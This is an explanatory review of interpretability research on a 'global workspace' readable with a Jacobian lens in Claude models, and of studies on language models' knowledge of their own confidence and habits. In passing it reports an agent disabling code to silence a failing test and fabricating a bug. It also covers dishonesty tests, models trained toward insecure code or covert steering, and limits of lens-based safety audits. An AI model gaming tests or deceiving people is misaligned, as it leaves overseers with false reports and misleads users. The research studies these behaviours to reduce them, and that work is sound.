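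The study takes its questions from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that goes back to Bernard Baars's work in the 1980s. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe the theory in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of reviews that Anthropic invited. According to the theory, the brain's many specialised processes, such as those that parse sentences or keep the body upright, mostly run in parallel without sharing their results. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited room, where all the other processes can read it. A person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and use it for an unfamiliar task. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something that does the same job in a language model, without taking a position on whether models have experiences.

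### The Jacobian lens

The residual stream at any layer is a long list of numbers without labels. The Jacobian lens turns it into a ranked list of words that the model is poised to say, either at once or later in the text. It relies on a measurement of how a small change to the stream at one layer would change the stream at the last layer:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the final vector changes as each number in the earlier vector changes. E stands for the average over positions and over a thousand passages of ordinary text. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by the averaged table and then applies the model's own last steps:

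lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) )

The term "norm" is the model's normalisation, W_U converts the result into a logit for every token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Averaging across texts separates directions that generally make the model more likely to say a word from directions whose effect depends on the particular text. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the later score of "spider" by 0.6 in a story, 0.5 in a letter and 0.4 in a recipe. The average is 0.5, so the lens links that direction to "spider". A push along another direction raises the score by 0.9 in the story but lowers it by 0.5 in the letter and 0.4 in the recipe. The average is zero, so the lens does not link that direction to the word.

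Each token in the vocabulary has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so a mixture of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the points reachable by adding positive amounts of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. Any activation can then be split into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

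In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In the last few layers, they match the token the model is about to produce. In the layers between, they often include words for things that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. For example, when the model reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, the readout includes "ERROR".

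### Reporting a thought and holding one

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the model answered "Soccer". They then ran the prompt again and swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the activations, leaving everything at right angles to those two vectors unchanged. The model then answered "Rugby".

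That result partly follows from the method, because the lens picks out directions that make a model say certain words. A harder test used concept vectors obtained without the lens, by recording activations on requests to talk about each concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. Only 6 to 7% of the variance of a typical concept vector lay in the J-space. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size. When the researchers also held the relevant J-space values fixed, the 5% fell to zero, so the remainder affected the answers only through the J-space.

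The model can also keep something in the J-space while it writes about something else. Gurnee and colleagues told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top entry in the readout was "orange" across a range of layers, and "thoughts" and "focused" also appeared. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readout contained "nine" and, at later layers, "seven".

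This control is imperfect. Telling the model not to think about a concept put it in the readout about as often as mentioning it did, and telling the model to focus on it raised that rate only modestly. Much of the apparent effect of instructions may therefore be a reaction to the word itself. Another experiment shows more clearly that instructions act on the J-space. Researchers showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the readout, but a probe for Python code that excluded the J-space hardly moved, though it responded strongly to real Python code. The instruction evidently added the concept of Python to the J-space without changing how the model encoded the code.

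### Reasoning with the same patterns

The method was designed to find states that the model can report, but the model also reasons with some of the states it finds. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the readout at intermediate layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

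Swapping the animal took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number of legs. If swapping the animal worked only because the "spider" vector contains some of the vector for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The same edit can change the answers to several kinds of question. When "France" was swapped for "China", the model's answer for the capital changed to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, argues that the computations behind these answers must all use one shared representation. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, a single edit would have changed at most one answer.

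Gurnee and colleagues made 192 such swaps among countries, months, animals and number words. The expected new answer came first in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked 42 times out of 48, while swaps between numbers never worked. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the workspace along directions other than the J-lens vectors for the number words.

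### Skills that bypass the J-space

A model can use a fact without drawing on the J-space for it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's J-space. When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when given that task, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern held across eight passages.

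"Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, including those that the swap did not affect. A word in the readout therefore doesn't show that the model is using it for the task.

Sometimes the information is absent from the readout until the model is asked about it. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters it has written. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the readout, and an edit that replaced any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear. The model answered 46, and the same edit changed its answer to 65. The model had already been using the line's length, but the question brought it into a form that the model could report.

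### Deleting the J-space

Each of these swaps changed one concept. To test what the J-space as a whole contributes, Gurnee and colleagues deleted its main contents. At every position, across a band of layers, they removed the activation's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors. They kept any vector whose token was among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the deletion would affect silent reasoning and not the words the model was about to produce. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

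The intact model answered nearly all two-step factual questions correctly, but heavy deletion reduced its accuracy to near zero. At most positions in ordinary text, the deletion disturbed the model's predictions much less. The researchers then tested a wider set of tasks, using an intact smaller model, Haiku 4.5, as a reference.

| Scores stayed at or near normal, even with heavy deletion | Scores fell well below those of the intact Haiku 4.5 |
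|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Trivia questions |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summarising |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Translating |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| | Writing sonnets |
| | Two-step factual questions |

The poor results on trivia questions show that Anthropic's summary is too broad when it lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. Exam questions also require facts, but they come with a list of options, so a model may need the J-space less to recognise a fact than to produce one.

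Removing part of a network's activity usually does some harm, so one control compared switching off the attention heads that carry J-space contents between positions with switching off random heads. Switching off the most specialised 1% of heads in the relevant layers reduced the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. Neither change had much effect on ordinary prediction. The most likely next token changed at 5% of positions without the specialised heads and at 2% without the random ones.

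The two columns of the table also differ in how much the model has to write, since most of the tasks it could still do need only a short choice. But the model can still write fluently too. Sonnet 4.5 continued the Spanish passage after the swap, and it still wrote coherent stories with its J-space deleted. With the deletion, it no longer made specific inferences about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and wrote a plausible generic continuation instead.

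### Working memory without self-understanding

The tasks that collapsed required the model to work something out silently and then use the result, but not to know how it had worked it out. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and had it answer without writing any steps. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the readout on the same sum also included "doubled", and swapping this for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

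Swapping the 4 or the 17, however, had essentially no effect. The model apparently adds them outside the J-space, and only the result enters it. Such a model could report that it had reached 21, but the J-space would give it no information about how. This is consistent with the 36 and 59 example, although that involved an older model. Even "doubled" is a functional abstraction of one step in the calculation, and leaves out everything about the neurons that carry it out.

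When deletion makes the model fail a two-step question, the simplest explanation is that the model has lost its intermediate result. On school mathematics problems, deletion did much less harm when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, which supports this explanation. Written steps can replace a missing working memory, but they would be a poor replacement for missing knowledge of the network's own structure, since they are about the problem.

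The deletion is inconclusive on its own. It removes the ten most active patterns regardless of what they represent, and these sometimes include patterns for words such as "thinking" and "focused", so a loss of self-representation could in principle contribute to the damage. The single swaps are better evidence. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes which animal the model represents but not any representation of its own processing, and this is enough to change the answer.

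Deleting part of the J-space also changes how models write about experience. Sonnet 4.5 and two Opus models normally use the language of feeling when asked to narrate their stream of consciousness. After the deletion, they wrote in a detached, mechanical style, while other disturbances of the same size left their language close to normal. But the deletion had the same effect when the models described a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space seems to support rich descriptions of anyone's experience, so the result is not evidence that deletion removes a model's view of itself.

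Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether J-space contents are second-order representations or only ordinary information in a more accessible form. They note that the J-space repeats content in verbal form and does not explicitly point to another state that holds it. For example, the pattern for "spider" represents spiders, not the model's own representation of spiders. On that reading, most of the J-space does not meet the standard, even though the model can report it.

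### Self-monitoring after post-training

Some J-space contents seem to concern the model itself, and these are much more common after post-training. Gurnee and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model on the same texts. In one text, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. While the post-trained model was still reading that sentence, its readout contained "unsafe" and "dangerous", whereas the base model's contained "pain" and "feels". Post-training had added the assistant's reaction to the message, which appeared before the assistant began its reply.

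The researchers then looked for reactions to the model's own behaviour. When Sonnet 4.5 played a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high at the start of its turn. They did not when it answered as Claude, and they never ranked high in the base model on the same transcripts. Still, "fictional" could describe the conversation as easily as the model's own behaviour.

An experiment on preferences is harder to explain that way. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, much more so than when they started the reply with a factual error or with a choice that was wrong for some other person. The objection did not appear in the model's reply, and in 88% of cases the model went on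 to argue for the option it had been given. The signal must depend on information about the model's own preferences, which the prompt did not contain. It may reflect only a mismatch between the given answer and the one the model would have produced.

Gurnee and colleagues told the base and post-trained models not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. The forbidden concept still appeared in both models' readouts in nearly every trial. The post-trained model's readouts also contained words beginning with "fail" in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% for the base model. Neither appeared when the models were told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, or thought about one's own thinking, but they have not shown that failing to suppress the concept causes the words. Suppression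 almost always failed, so there were hardly any successful trials for comparison, and the words could be a response to the instruction itself.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, distinguish two abilities they think a conscious machine would need. Global availability means the system can select a piece of information and use it flexibly. Self-monitoring means it can gather information about itself and use that in its reasoning. They find good evidence of global availability in Claude but only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They want to know whether the J-space also encodes the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge.

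They were especially struck that the base model already has a workspace but does not seem to monitor itself. If that is right, a network can develop and rely on a shared working memory before it develops much of a self-representation. The base model's 17% and 30% are a reason for caution, but this order fits the deletion results.

### Training the reflection, changing the behaviour

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change what it does in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They had Haiku 4.5 begin ten thousand tasks, stopped it partway through each one, and added a question, such as whether there were principles it should be thinking about. In one case, the model had just disabled part of a program to silence a failing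 test.

To produce the answers, they showed the model some principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection on the task in its own words. They then removed the principles from the final examples and trained the model only on the reflections. They did not train it on continuing the task, and they did not ask it to reflect in the later tests.

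One test put the model in the place of an agent that had failed to find a software bug, had created one itself, and now had to summarise its progress. Another gave it a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive, such as a medical consultant told to promote traditional remedies over evidence-based medicine. A separate language model scored how dishonest the replies were, from 0 to 1. The researchers repeated both tests after removing the J-lens vectors that training had made more active for words about ethics and reflection.

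| | Fabricated bug | Instructions to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, vectors removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

In the bug test, removing the vectors undid most of the improvement and had no effect on the untrained model, which is strong evidence that training worked through them. The deception test is less clear because removing the vectors raised the trained model's score by 0.18 and the untrained model's by 0.10, so only part of the rise is specific to the training.

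Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the study at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). He liked this experiment but thought several theories of language models could have motivated it, so its success is little evidence for the workspace account in particular. He also warned, about related experiments, that removing a word's vector may simply stop a model from writing the word, which then affects what the model does next. That could explain some of the effect here too. Either way, the reflections were about honest conduct and the task, so the model's behaviour improved without it learning anything about its own mechanism.

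### Replication and criticism

Nanda and two of his students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 passages of text. Swapping words in the J-space had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and telling it to hold something in mind worked moderately well. The layers fell into bands, as in Claude, but less cleanly. The results on translated concepts and misspelled words replicated, but those on rhyme planning and multi-step arithmetic did not. Nanda thinks this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

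The results on two-step questions are harder to interpret, because a model could answer such questions without reasoning in two steps. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might find a general "Frenchness" and the idea of a capital city in parallel, then add the two to get Paris. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept at middle layers worked better than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better, so the replication doesn't confirm that Qwen reasons in steps through its J-space. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could manage were too easy, with pairs as closely related as France and Paris.

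Nanda is still persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful access to it. He is less sure of the detailed claims about its properties and takes no firm view on the comparison with the brain.

In the collection of invited commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that some representations in Claude are available for report and reasoning in a way that others are not, but they doubt the study has shown that these form a single workspace. Some might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with stories, each through its own mechanism. The lens selects directions that influence the model's later words, so the representations it finds might have little else in common. The study also found that certain attention heads specialise in carrying J-space contents. This is some evidence of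 a shared mechanism, but Butlin and colleagues consider it inconclusive because the heads might carry only parts of the J-space.

The size of the workspace is also uncertain. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time. Dehaene and Naccache point out that this is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory. But many of these vectors describe the same thing. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the readout at any point, and only one or two at any single layer.

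Some of the uncertainty comes from the lens, which has vectors only for concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" is not a single token in Claude's vocabulary, so it appears as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built a version for longer words by averaging a model's activations just before each word would naturally come next. This version identifies "blackmail" correctly, but it sometimes shows the answer too early and misses the intermediate steps. Both versions list concepts without showing how they are related, so a readout with "user", "deceive" and "model" would not show who was deceiving whom. Some readouts make no sense to anyone, and nobody has yet explained what determines whether a representation enters the J-space. These gaps matter for the safety audits in which Anthropic has begun to use the lens, because auditors could miss a plan that had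 no single-word name or that had become automatic through repetition.

Nanda's team also reported a finding that was not in the original study. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase, and some of them, such as one for "what does it mean", appeared when the model read an ambiguous sentence. Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the researchers pushed its activations away from these tokens, it could miss the joke and explain the nutritional benefits of eggs. Nanda's best guess is that the tokens represent a process of interpretation that the model has started. If so, they represent what the model is doing as well as what it is reading. The evidence is preliminary. The team chose the examples by hand, and removing the tokens had little effect unless the researchers pushed the activations further in the opposite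 direction, which can also damage a model's performance in other ways.

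## What language models know about their own knowledge and behaviour

Dehaene and Naccache wanted to know whether Claude's workspace also holds the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge. This information can help any model score higher on many tasks without making it more capable. It doesn't have to include anything about how the model works inside.

### The value of leaving a question blank

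Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts c points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for a blank. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, the model can expect p − c(1 − p) points from giving it. This is above zero only if

p > c / (1 + c).

With c = 1, the threshold is one half. On a test where half the questions are easy for the model (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.3), an easy question earns 0.8 points on average and a hard one loses 0.4. A model that answers everything therefore averages 0.2 points per question. If it leaves the hard half blank, its average doubles to 0.4, although its chance of answering any given question correctly hasn't changed.

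How useful this is depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess, so a test that counts only right answers doesn't reward it for using information about its own limits. With a penalty of c = 3, it should answer only when its confidence is above 75%.

A model that knows only its overall accuracy gains nothing here. It is right 60% of the time, which is above the threshold for c = 1, so it answers every question. It would still be perfectly calibrated, because it would state 60% confidence every time. To abstain well, a model needs to be more confident on the questions it will get right than on those it will get wrong.

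The formula does not refer to how the model finds its answers. Not every estimate of p is self-knowledge, either. A model can guess from the wording, as anyone could, that a question about a village mayor in 1911 is harder than one about the capital of France. Researchers therefore have to show that a model's estimate draws on more than the question.

### Confidence in answers

Training on text tends to give a base model calibrated probabilities for the next token. If a word follows in seven out of ten similar passages, the model's average error is lowest when it gives that word a probability of 0.7. But Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) point out in *Looking Inward* that this does not make a model calibrated about whether it knows the answer to a question before it has answered. The probabilities a model gives to finished answers can also be poorly calibrated. Jiang, Araki and colleagues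 (2020) found this in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* when they tested T5, BART and GPT-2, three strong models of the time, on question answering.

Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues. They found that larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, although replacing one option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration. They then had models read several of their own answers to a question and estimate the probability that a particular one was true, called P(True). Accuracy was higher on the questions where a sampled answer scored above 0.5, so a model could improve its accuracy by abstaining on the rest.

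Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. The estimates reflected source material in the prompt and hints for solving a mathematics problem. This does not show that the models consulted their own knowledge, because any reader can see that a hint makes a problem easier. A better test is whether a model predicts its own knowledge more accurately than another model can. According to Binder and colleagues, the 2022 study ran this test on models of GPT-3's generation, with mixed but generally positive results.

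Even a good confidence estimate is about the answer, not the process behind it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Interpretability* that such an estimate could come from direct information about internal operations, but also from common-sense reasoning or inference over the model's outputs.

### Features that mark a name as familiar

Some models carry an internal signal of this kind. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

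They then looked for features that were active on one group of names but not the other, using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The best features distinguished the two groups for all four kinds of name and were in the middle layers. One was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

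To find out whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Google had trained this version to decline when it lacks information. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined almost every time. The vector they added was about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so this result alone could reflect an extreme disturbance, although they also tested random features at the same strength for comparison. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights is a milder test, and it made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

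The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the features they found control refusals in the chat model. The base model evidently already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training linked that distinction to refusal. The "unknown" feature also weakens the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name.

In 2025, the Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition also found a related circuit in that model. Features for declining to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known names suppress them. This suppression also explains some errors. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Recognising his name apparently suppressed the refusal, even though the model did not know the answer.

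Familiarity with a name is therefore only a rough guide to knowing the answer. The "known" feature is also ambiguous in the same way as the marker in bubble sort. It could mean that a person is famous or that the model can recall facts about them, and the two nearly always go together. They can be separated using songs released after the model's training data ends, which may be famous but absent from that data. On 283 such songs, the "unknown" features were more active and the "known" features less active, which suggests that the features track what the model has learned rather than fame. Ferrando and colleagues caution that this awareness may be specific to recalling facts.

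### Acting on confidence

A model can write a convincing account of its doubts because its training text contains many human ones. Ackerman argues in *Introspection in LLMs* that a model that cannot introspect is also unlikely to say so, since few texts contain such an admission. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore requires models to act on their confidence rather than describe it. Researchers test animals in a similar way, by letting them skip trials when they are unsure.

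In the Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, whose performance on other questions it has already seen. The aim is for the pair to get as many right answers as possible. A model with useful information about its own confidence should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself. Ackerman tested each model on the same questions beforehand, then measured how well those results predicted its decisions after allowing for clues that anyone could use, such as the topic and length of the question. This partial correlation would be 1 if a model used information about its own confidence perfectly. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, it never exceeded 0.3.

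This measure is strict because a model can be confidently wrong. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also used the entropy of the answer options, which is low when the model is confident. Entropy predicted the decisions better, with a partial correlation of almost 0.5 for the best model. Some models passed hardly any questions to a teammate, even one who had always been right, so habits from post-training may hide part of what they know. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones generally did better.

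The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate what it would say. The model sees a question it has answered before, with a message that its answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. It cannot see the old answer, so it has to work out what it would have said. Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed, so Ackerman compared the game with a neutral version in which the earlier answer was lost in transmission. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game, it scores one half, because it has gained 40 of a possible 80 percentage points. Actual scores were modest, and some models seemed to use other strategies, but none of the alternatives that Ackerman tested could explain the success of OpenAI's GPT models.

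### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues tested this kind of prediction more directly. A model might continue the words "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". The researchers asked the model for a property of that continuation, such as its second letter, without letting it write the continuation first. They also asked whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money.

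Before any special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on different sets of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained models on each other's behaviour, to see whether a different model with the same examples could do as well.

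| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the difference cannot come from one being more capable. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%.

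The models also learned how likely each of their answers was, although the training examples showed only the most likely one. For example, if a model answers "cat" 60% of the time when asked for an animal, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. On sequences of animals, training Llama on its own behaviour cut the average error in such predictions from 23.0 to 8.7, while training across models left it at 21.3.

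In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

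### Running the same function again

None of these results requires a model to hold a description of itself. Suppose a user asks a sorting program what the second item would be if it sorted the list 4, 2, 3, 1. The program can sort the list, read off the second item, and answer 2. If a programmer changes it to sort in descending order, it will correctly answer 3, although nobody has updated any description. A program that sorts in the opposite direction would predict the first program's output badly.

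If a system computes f(x) from an input x, and g picks out a property of the result, the system can predict that property by computing g(f(x)). Another system with a different function, f′, can compute only g(f′(x)) unless it learns to imitate f. The first system therefore has an advantage in predicting its own behaviour, and if its behaviour changes, its predictions change to match. It needs no self-model to do this, because it uses f without representing it.

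Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts properties of its own output through what they call self-simulation. It would work out its continuation in earlier layers and extract the property in later ones. This would explain why the models could not beat the guessing baseline when asked to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review or the length of a reply. These all depend on more text than a model can produce in a single pass. A model also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether it would give in to cues such as a user asking "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

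Self-simulation does require one additional skill, which is to treat a hypothetical prompt as if it were real, then use the result without writing it out. The poor scores before training suggest that training added this skill. Binder and colleagues think a similar process could underlie a model's knowledge of what it knows. The model might generate an answer internally and turn that answer's probability into a statement such as "I'm 80% confident".

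### Comparing a model with its near-twins

Models such as Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so a model's statements may match its own behaviour best even if it does not examine its internal states. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by comparing 21 open models, including versions of the same model trained from different random starting weights.

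Song and colleagues used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in a single respect. They measured each model's knowledge by how much more probability it assigned to one sentence than to the other. They also asked each model in words which sentence was better, and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. If a model's replies draw on its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match those probabilities more closely than they match a very similar model's.

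On the 294 pairs on which the models differed enough to be informative, the correlation between what a model stated and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and the correlation with a near-twin's probabilities was about the same. The result was similar when the models chose between two possible next words, whether in news articles, encyclopedia text, nonsense sentences or random lists of words.

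The low correlation is also evidence against self-simulation in this setting, since the answers of a model that reran its own predictions should have closely matched its own probabilities. Both methods gave accurate answers, so the models had not simply misunderstood the questions about grammar. Their ability to talk about grammar seems to be partly separate from the knowledge they use to produce sentences, much as Claude's account of addition is separate from how it adds.

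These models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder's models also did poorly before they were trained in it, so the two studies are compatible. But Song and colleagues point out that Binder's experiment did not control for similarity between models, so ordinary differences between them may account for part of the advantage it found for self-prediction. Repeating the experiment with a very similar model as the outside predictor would show how much of the advantage those differences explain.

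Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report in *Me, Myself, and π* that, without special training, models did better overall on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021). The tasks test only a model's knowledge of its policy (the π of the title), which is the rule that gives the probability of each next word. The paper treats knowledge of internal activations and circuits separately, and describes it as very limited even in large models. In one task, a model predicts a particular word of its own reply. In another, it identifies which of several paraphrased questions led to a reply it gave. It also writes clues for a secret word, which a fresh copy of the model has to guess.

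That comparison did not control for how similar the models were, so Song and colleagues' objection applies. Nearly all the models also scored above 90% on the clue game, so it distinguishes poorly between them.

In the most striking result, GPT-5.2 predicted the verdicts it would reach on ethical dilemmas after written reasoning, and its predictions were closer to those verdicts than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But if reasoning usually makes verdicts less extreme, there may be a simpler explanation, which is that the model hedges when it predicts. Suppose its immediate answer favours one option with 95% probability and its reasoned verdict favours the same option with 65%. A prediction of 75% would be closer to the reasoned verdict even if the model did not know where its reasoning would lead.

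### Describing a learned habit

Self-simulation less easily explains how models know their broad tendencies, which show up across many choices. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples that showed a habit, such as choosing a gamble over a smaller but certain reward, without describing it. They then asked the models about themselves without including examples of the habit, so the models could not infer it from the conversation. Models trained to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking, and models trained to write insecure code could state that their code was insecure.

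Song and colleagues suggest that the model's original training text may have linked the behaviour to the description. For example, people who post unsafe code may also say that it is unsafe. The model could then learn both together, without examining itself.

A very small change to a model can be enough to produce such descriptions. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of Betley's experiments with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and kept the original weights fixed. They restricted the adapter to one layer and to rank 1, so it could respond to only one pattern in its input and write only one pattern in its output. In the third experiment, Make Me Say, a model learns to steer a conversation so that the other person says a secret word, here "ring" or "spring".

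| Learned habit | Accurate self-descriptions, minimal adapter | Accurate self-descriptions, larger adapters in every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | 56% | 68% |

Bozoukov and colleagues replaced the adapter with a single fixed vector added to the activations and got about the same rates. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and applying one habit's vector had little effect on reports about the other. This is evidence against a general ability to inspect habits.

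It also suggests how a model could give an accurate report without inspecting its own state. A constant push towards risk would make the model choose the gamble and also make it more likely to say "risk" when asked which it prefers. Lindsey's thought experiment about the word "love" raises the same possibility. The report would still depend causally on the state that drives the behaviour, but the model would not need to represent that state as its own.

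A result from Naphade and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. They trained Qwen3-8B to give particular words in response to certain questions, and it became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" But a model that has learned to respond to a prompt with a given word may give that word here too, regardless of the new question.

### Reporting the weights behind a choice

A single push less easily explains a report of several independent numbers. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with random preferences about five attributes of a product. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. In a simplified case with two attributes, he might give natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −50, with each attribute scaled from 0 to 1. A bright flat with a high ceiling (0.9 and 0.8) scores 72 − 40 = 32. A darker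 flat with a low ceiling (0.5 and 0.1) scores 40 − 5 = 35, so Macbeth prefers the darker one.

Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on 50 choices per character but never showed them the weights. They then used each model's later choices to estimate the weights it had learned, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute. Reported and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions of the models without this training produced reports almost unrelated to the learned weights, so common sense about flats could not explain the result.

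Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for new characters whose preferences the researchers had not taught. The highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

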